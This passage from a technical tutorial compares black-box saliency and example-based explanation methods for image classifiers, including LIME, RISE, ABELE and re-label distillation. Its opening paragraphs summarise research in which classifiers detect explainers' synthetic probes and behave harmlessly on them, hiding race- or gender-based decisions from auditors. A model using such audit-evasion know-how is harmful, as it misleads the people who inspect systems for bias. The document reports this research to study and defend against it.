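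Slack and colleagues tested this on tables of criminal defendants, US communities and loan applicants, with biased models that used only race or gender. When the harmless model used a single unrelated feature, LIME ranked that feature first, instead of race or gender, for 100% of held-out defendants and communities and 91% of loan applicants. SHAP made the same error somewhat less often, for 84% of defendants, 100% of communities and 85% of loan applicants. On real cases, the combined classifiers made exactly the same decisions as the biased models.

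The deception failed when the detector was poor, and both explainers still found race in the defendants' data. LIME was fooled once the detector's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8. SHAP began to be fooled at about 0.45, but more gradually.

Realistic probes should therefore help, and sometimes do. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, gave LIME three data generators and let the attacker train the detector with the same generators. The random forest and radial basis function generators made LIME considerably harder to fool on two of the three data sets. The third generator, a VAE, made LIME easier to fool than its ordinary noise did, which the researchers attribute to badly chosen settings. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) looks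 for anomalous answers instead, and found SHAP easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's probes are more realistic. In *SHLIME* (2025), a simple two-dimensional plot could still separate LIME's probes from real records.

These experiments all used tabular data, so they don't show how easily a classifier's owner could detect photographs generated by a VAE. Their blur probably makes them easy to recognize, even when the scene looks natural. The user can estimate the risk by training a detector on real photographs and VAE reconstructions. If the detector separates them easily, the owner could too. A service could also notice 1,000 nearly identical images arriving from one account, whichever generator made them.

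Held-out fidelity can't detect this problem, because the classifier gives the same harmless outputs on held-out probes as on training probes. A better test uses real images, such as 50 frames from a video of the bowl. If the student predicts the classifier's outputs well on held-out probes but fails on these frames, either the VAE is missing something or the classifier treats artificial images differently from real ones.

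### Symptoms, causes and an invented example

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High training accuracy, held-out accuracy near the majority rate | Too many weights for the number of probes | Use a coarser grid, a stronger penalty or more probes |
| A flexible model predicts held-out probes much better than the student | Curved boundary | Reduce the noise scale or compare with one named rival |
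| Signed maps from new seeds barely correlate | Sampling noise | Average several runs or use larger blocks |
| Shuffled labels leave a copy of the photograph | Uncentred pixels or a missing intercept | Centre the pixels and refit the intercept |
| Absolute maps show the fish even after shuffling | The VAE varies the fish most | Compare signed maps and hide blocks no stronger than shuffled ones |
| The map survives random classifier weights | Multiplication by pixel values, or a photograph with only one object | Display weights or covariances and test a scene with two objects |
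| A planted patch is missing from the map | The generator never varies it | Retrain the generator, or cover the patch and query directly |
| The patch also appears for the control classifier | The map follows visual prominence | Treat the patch as unproven and query with and without it |
| Good fidelity on probes, poor fidelity on real frames | Unrealistic probes or a misleading classifier | Improve the generator and rely on real images |

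In an invented example, a user generates 1,000 probes of the goldfish photograph, and the classifier still labels 62% of them goldfish. The student matches the classifier's labels on 76% of the 700 probes used for training. The map, drawn as absolute weight times standard deviation, shows a clear fish shape on a dark background.

The student classified 96 of the 150 held-out probes correctly, an accuracy of 0.64. Always predicting "kept" would give 93 correct. The student predicted "shifted" for only nine probes and was right for six of them. Random guessing with a fair coin would get at least six of nine right about a quarter of the time. Of 99 students trained on shuffled labels, 11 did as well or better.

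A second run with new noise produces another clear fish, and the absolute maps from the two runs correlate at 0.60. But maps fitted to shuffled labels also show a fish, and they correlate with the real map almost as strongly, at 0.58. The signed maps from the two real runs correlate at only 0.09. The fish comes from what the VAE varies and would appear with almost any labels.

The user should reject this map, since this student provides no usable evidence about whether the classifier uses or ignores the fish. Before querying the classifier again, the user can average the existing probes over 16 by 16 blocks and rerun the checks that need no new queries.

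## Related methods and when to choose them

If coarser blocks don't fix the saliency map, a different method might. Re-label distillation generates its probe images with a VAE, needs probabilities from the classifier, fits a linear model to pixels and presents the result as a saliency map. Every alternative below except DeepVID differs in at least one of these four ways.

### LIME

LIME divides the photograph into segments (superpixels) and makes each probe by covering a random selection of them. It records the classifier's probability for one class on each probe, then fits a surrogate, which is a weighted linear model with one input per segment. A sparsity step usually keeps only a few segments, and LIME highlights these for the user.

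Suppose LIME shows or covers each segment with equal probability, independently of the others, and gives all probes the same weight. With enough probes, the coefficient of segment $j$ then approaches

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

where $f$ is the class probability and $z_j$ records whether the segment is visible. The coefficient is the average probability with the segment visible minus the average with it covered. Both averages come from photographs in which about half the other segments are missing, so the coefficient doesn't describe what would happen if the user covered only that segment.

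A classifier might output "goldfish" with probability 1 when both the fish and the bowl are visible, and 0 otherwise. When the fish is visible, the bowl is also visible half the time, so the average output is 0.5. When the fish is covered, the output is always 0, so the fish's coefficient is 0.5. The coefficient is also 0.5 for a classifier that needs only one of the two, as in the earlier example with two goldfish, so both classifiers get the same map even though they work differently.

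LIME's weighting helps here because it gives more influence to probes that keep most of the photograph. If the fish and the bowl are each visible, independently, in 80% of the weighted sample, their coefficients become 0.8 when both are needed and 0.2 when either is enough. Querying the classifier twice, once with only the fish covered and once with only the bowl covered, settles which case holds.

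The other weak point is the segmentation. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not match the regions that matter. Guidotti and colleagues found that LIME's maps of handwritten digits and clothing marked nearly the whole image, in areas that were entirely positive or entirely negative, and suspect that the segmentation is the cause.

LIME is still the better choice for testing the effect of removing a recognisable part, such as the bowl. It needs no generator, and its fit is much better determined. With 50 segments and 1,000 queries, LIME has 20 queries per weight, whereas re-label distillation has about 150 weights per query.

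### RISE

RISE also hides parts of the photograph, but it uses neither segments nor a fitted model. Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask in three steps.

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, which gives it soft edges.
3. Crop a 224 by 224 window at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.

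Multiplying the photograph by the mask dims the hidden parts towards black. The grid keeps the number of possible patterns to $2^{49}$, about 560 trillion, which is tiny next to the $2^{50{,}176}$ ways of hiding single pixels. For $N$ masks $M_i$, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $x \odot M_i$ is the masked photograph and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. The score estimates the average class probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

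An irrelevant pixel therefore scores the overall average probability, not 0. Suppose the goldfish probability is 0.8 when the fish is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, and nothing else matters. A pixel on the fish then scores 0.8 and a pixel on the gravel scores 0.5. Subtracting the average, 0.5, leaves 0.3 and 0. Each is the covariance between the pixel's mask value and the probability, divided by the average mask value. So RISE is also a covariance map, computed from visibility instead of colour. LIME without its weighting would give the fish a coefficient of 0.6, twice the centred RISE score.

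The published RISE formula omits the subtraction, which makes the map noisier. If a gravel pixel happens to be visible slightly more often than average, its score goes up even though it has no effect. In the example, with hard-edged masks and 4,000 queries, the noise on irrelevant pixels has a standard deviation of about 0.009. Subtracting the average probability from every $f$ first reduces it to about 0.005, which would otherwise take nearly four times as many queries. This change is worth making whenever RISE is used, since it needs no extra queries.

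Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that processing thousands of masks per photograph takes a lot of computation and that some maps are noisy, especially when objects differ in size. The cells are 32 pixels wide, so the map can locate the fish but can hardly pick out its eye.

RISE can produce a map for every class from one batch of queries, because the masks are the same and only the weights change. In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 also gave some probability to "cow". The RISE map for "cow" picked out the black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data had few black sheep. A two-class student cannot show this unless the user relabels the probes and retrains it. The RISE formula also works for a captioning model, using the probability of one word instead of the class probability.

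RISE suits a user who can get class probabilities from the classifier and run several thousand queries, but has no generator. It can also confirm a map from re-label distillation, because its test images have black patches, whereas the VAE's are blurry. If both methods highlight the fish, neither flaw can easily explain the agreement.

### DeepVID

*DeepVID* has the same design as re-label distillation except for the relabelling. Wang's team evaluated it partly through case studies with deep-learning experts, whereas re-label distillation was tested without users.

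Keeping the original classes is practical when there are few of them. For ten handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, a linear student has 7,840 weights, which can be shown as ten small pictures, one per digit. A user who wants to know why the classifier returned "four" can compare the pictures for "four" and "nine". This is more informative than a single map of "four" against everything else, and the student is still small. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is more sensible to relabel the images or to contrast the class with one chosen alternative.

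### ABELE

ABELE differs more from re-label distillation. It generates probes with an adversarial autoencoder and a genetic search, needs only the name of the classifier's top class, and fits a decision tree to the latent vectors. It shows the user a map and new images, some of which the classifier puts in the same class as the original (exemplars) and some in another (counter-exemplars).

The tree determines how those images are generated. The conditions it checks on the latent vector to classify the original image form a rule. Guidotti and colleagues then look for rules that lead to a different class while breaking as few of those conditions as possible. The decoder turns random latent vectors that satisfy the first rule into exemplars, and those that satisfy one of the other rules into counter-exemplars.

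Such a rule is useless to a person in its raw form because it refers to latent coordinates that nobody can picture. For one photograph of a mole, a later application of ABELE produced a rule with six conditions, the first being that latent coordinate 7 is above −1.01. At or below that value, the tree predicts basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Anyone can compare two photographs without knowing what coordinate 7 represents.

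ABELE's saliency map measures something different from the other maps in this comparison. Each pixel gets the median difference between the original and the exemplars:

$$s[i] = \mathrm{median}_{h}\,(x[i] - h[i])$$

where $h$ runs over the exemplars. Guidotti and colleagues read a value near zero as a part that has to stay as it is, and a large value as a part that can change without affecting the class. A boot may have a higher neck, for example, but the space between two trouser legs has to remain.

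I find this reading too generous. If the autoencoder never changes the background, the difference there is zero whether or not the classifier uses it. If five exemplars differ from the original at some pixel by −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the median is also zero, although four of the five changed the pixel and kept the class. And if the autoencoder reproduces a pixel badly every time, the map shows that pixel as free to vary. Comparing the exemplars with the reconstruction of the original, instead of the original, would fix only the last problem.

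The published experiments are mixed. Guidotti and colleagues took pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs that a deep network had assigned to the same class, and divided the change in the map by the change in the image. The worst-case ratio averaged 1.92 for LIME, 0.58 for ABELE and 0.47 for a plain gradient map (lower is better). Doubling every score on a map would double this ratio, so the comparison is fair only if all the maps use the same scale.

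Another test measured how often the classifier kept its prediction when the lowest-scoring pixels were masked. ABELE did best on CIFAR-10 whether the mask was black, grey or white. On handwritten digits it was among the best with grey or white masks but did poorly with black.

The evaluation had no human participants, so it tested the example images with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one. The classifier was more accurate with up to four exemplars and counter-exemplars than with real images chosen by two standard selection methods. With more, its accuracy fell and one of the selection methods did better, but a person would probably look at only a few examples.

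### Skin lesions and a user study

*Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) extends ABELE from tiny images to 224 by 224 pixel photographs of skin lesions. The researchers trained a ResNet50 to distinguish eight diagnoses, using a public collection of 25,331 images.

The generator was the hard part because an ordinary adversarial autoencoder suffered from mode collapse, in which the decoder produces the same few images whatever the input, so every exemplar would look alike. Training in six stages solved this. It started with images of 7 by 7 pixels and doubled the size each time, so that the network learned the broad shape of a lesion before its texture. Training also added noise to the images and had the discriminator compare whole batches, which makes repeated images detectable.

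The final autoencoder had 256 latent coordinates. Its reconstruction error ranged from 0.08 for the most common diagnosis to 0.24 for the rarest. This is a drawback in medicine, because the autoencoder is worst at reconstructing the lesions that doctors have seen least often.

The classifier averaged 83.8% accuracy across the eight diagnoses on images held back from training, but only 48.8% on the official test set. That set includes lesions that belong to none of the eight, and Metta and colleagues think these may account for part of the drop. The classifier still assigns one of the eight diagnoses to such a lesion, and the autoencoder, trained only on those eight, will generate plausible exemplars of the assigned diagnosis.

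*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence on whether people would notice. It reports a survey of 156 people, from dermatologists to people with no medical training. In each of ten questions, participants saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw another lesion with the classifier's diagnosis and rated their confidence in that diagnosis from 0 to 100, before and after seeing ABELE's images.

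Participants chose the right diagnosis 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those with a background in medicine or dermatology were right 91% of the time, and those without medical knowledge 79%. These are good results, but everyone saw the explanations, so the study cannot show how well they would have done without them.

Average confidence in the classifier rose from 67.7 to 77.1 after participants saw example images. In the sixth of the ten questions, the researchers inserted a wrong diagnosis and misleading example images that supported it. Participants were suspicious at first, since their initial confidence was 53.1, the lowest for any question. Seeing the example images then raised it by 22%, the largest increase in the survey.

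The study's most important result is that the exemplar images made the classifier more convincing when it was wrong, which should worry anyone who wants to show exemplars to doctors. Metta and colleagues suggest that people reject one piece of bad advice but accept it when further advice agrees.

Medical experts became more careful afterwards. Their confidence averaged 78.0 over the first five questions, 56.2 on the wrong one and 64.0 over the last four. The whole sample showed no statistically significant drop. Participants also rated exemplars as more helpful than counter-exemplars, although counter-exemplars give a doctor more reason to doubt.

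ABELE is preferable when the classifier returns only labels, the audience can judge example images, and someone has the resources to train a good generator. Metta and colleagues describe that training as time-consuming, and producing a single explanation can also be slow.

### Networks trained to explain

All the methods so far start afresh with each photograph. Another approach trains a network once to output a saliency map for any image. The training images then serve as the probes, and explaining a new photograph takes one pass through that network.

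Wan and colleagues describe two systems that transfer a classifier's behaviour to a model that is easier to interpret. IA-ViT works with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines them using weights called attention. It trains a second module to reproduce the classifier's class probabilities, and that module's attention weights form the saliency map. ELUDE fits a linear classifier to concept labels, such as "orange" or "has fins". It gives a global explanation in words, but it requires images with such labels.

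This approach is more efficient for large numbers of images. If training takes one query for each of a million images, it uses as many queries as about 1,000 runs of re-label distillation. A hospital with 50,000 scans would soon save queries overall, but a user with a single image would use far more than re-label distillation needs.

Wan and colleagues call distillation a pragmatic route to faithful explanations. I am more cautious, because an explainer can match a classifier's outputs without relying on the same features. If fish and bowls always occur together, an explainer can reproduce every probability using the bowl while the classifier uses the fish. Some explainers learn from maps drawn by people, and Petsiuk and colleagues object that these do not describe the classifier very faithfully.

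Checking a trained explainer also takes a lot of computation, because testing it against a classifier with random weights means training it again from the beginning. If the owner of the service updates the classifier, the explainer continues to describe the old version until someone retrains it.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a version of the photograph changed, ideally as little as possible, so that the classifier puts it in a different class. ABELE's counter-exemplars are one example. The user sees the two images side by side, perhaps with their difference, and the method doesn't strictly need a surrogate.

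Re-label distillation already produces counterfactuals, because every probe with the label 0 is one. The closest one in latent space is a natural choice, and the halving search described for the labelling step moves it nearer to the boundary in about ten queries. The difference image should compare this counterfactual with the VAE's reconstruction of the photograph, because a comparison with the photograph itself would also include everything the VAE blurred.

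Since then, black-box methods have moved from small autoencoders to diffusion models. Kim and colleagues' FreeMCG, presented in 2025, can generate counterfactual images as well as maps. To make a counterfactual, the user changes the photograph step by step in the direction given by FreeMCG's formula until the prediction changes. Each step needs its own batch of queries, so 20 steps of 100 queries would take 2,000 queries for a single image.

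A counterfactual is narrower in scope than a saliency map, but it proves that one particular combination of changes is enough to alter the prediction, which no saliency map does. If several things changed at once, as in most generated probes, the user still doesn't know which one mattered. Many other combinations of changes may also alter the prediction. Showing three or four counterfactuals that lead to different classes is safer than showing one, and editing a single region at a time is safer still.

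### Comparison

| Method | Classifier must return | Queries per photograph | Training beforehand | Resolution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-label distillation | Probabilities and top class | About 1,000 | VAE | One weight per colour channel of each pixel, limited by the VAE | Far more weights than probes |
| LIME | Probability of one class | About 1,000 | None | One segment | Depends on the segmentation and on unnatural patches |
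| RISE | Probability of one class | 4,000 to 8,000 | None | About 32 pixels | Many queries, noisy maps |
| DeepVID | Probabilities | One per neighbour | VAE | Limited by the VAE | Unwieldy with many classes |
| ABELE | Top class | Up to 10,000 with the settings of LORE, its predecessor | Adversarial autoencoder | Limited by the autoencoder | Hard to train, persuasive even when the classifier is wrong |
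| Trained explainer | Usually probabilities | None or one | Explainer network and many queries | Depends on the network, often one patch | May match the outputs for different reasons |
| Counterfactual images | Top class, or probabilities for a guided search | From about ten to several thousand | Generator | Full image | Changes several things at once |

### Three cases

Some users have no suitable generator. For example, a factory uses a classifier to find cracks in X-rays of welds and has only 300 images. A VAE trained on so few would probably blur away the cracks, and a public one trained on animals and furniture would do no better. RISE is the better choice if the service allows 4,000 queries, with smaller cells because cracks are thin. A 14 by 14 grid has cells 16 pixels wide, but it has four times as many cells as a 7 by 7 grid, so the map will need more queries. With a budget of 1,000,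 LIME is more practical, using a regular grid because segments of similar colour may merge a crack with its surroundings. Filling the hidden parts with the typical grey of sound metal should disturb the classifier less than filling them with black.

Some classifiers return only a label, such as a plant-identification service that gives just a species name. ABELE works as published in this case if the user can train its autoencoder. Without one, RISE and LIME still work if the user replaces the probability with 1 when the name stays the same and 0 when it changes. For example, suppose hard-edged masks hide half the cells at a time, so that a pixel on the flower is visible in about 2,000 of 4,000 masked photographs. If 1,200 of the 4,000 keep the name, and the pixel is visible in 1,080 of those, then the name survives in 54% of the photographs that show the pixel, compared with 30% overall.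 If almost no masked photograph keeps its name, it is better to hide a quarter of the cells at a time.

**Examples instead of a heat map.** A heat map over a mole does little to help a dermatologist understand why the classifier classified it as a melanoma. Counter-exemplars, such as the most similar image that the classifier labels benign, are more useful. The example images should come with the class probabilities and with real photographs from confirmed cases, because generated images can make a wrong diagnosis look right. It would also help to ask the dermatologist for her own diagnosis before she sees any of the examples.
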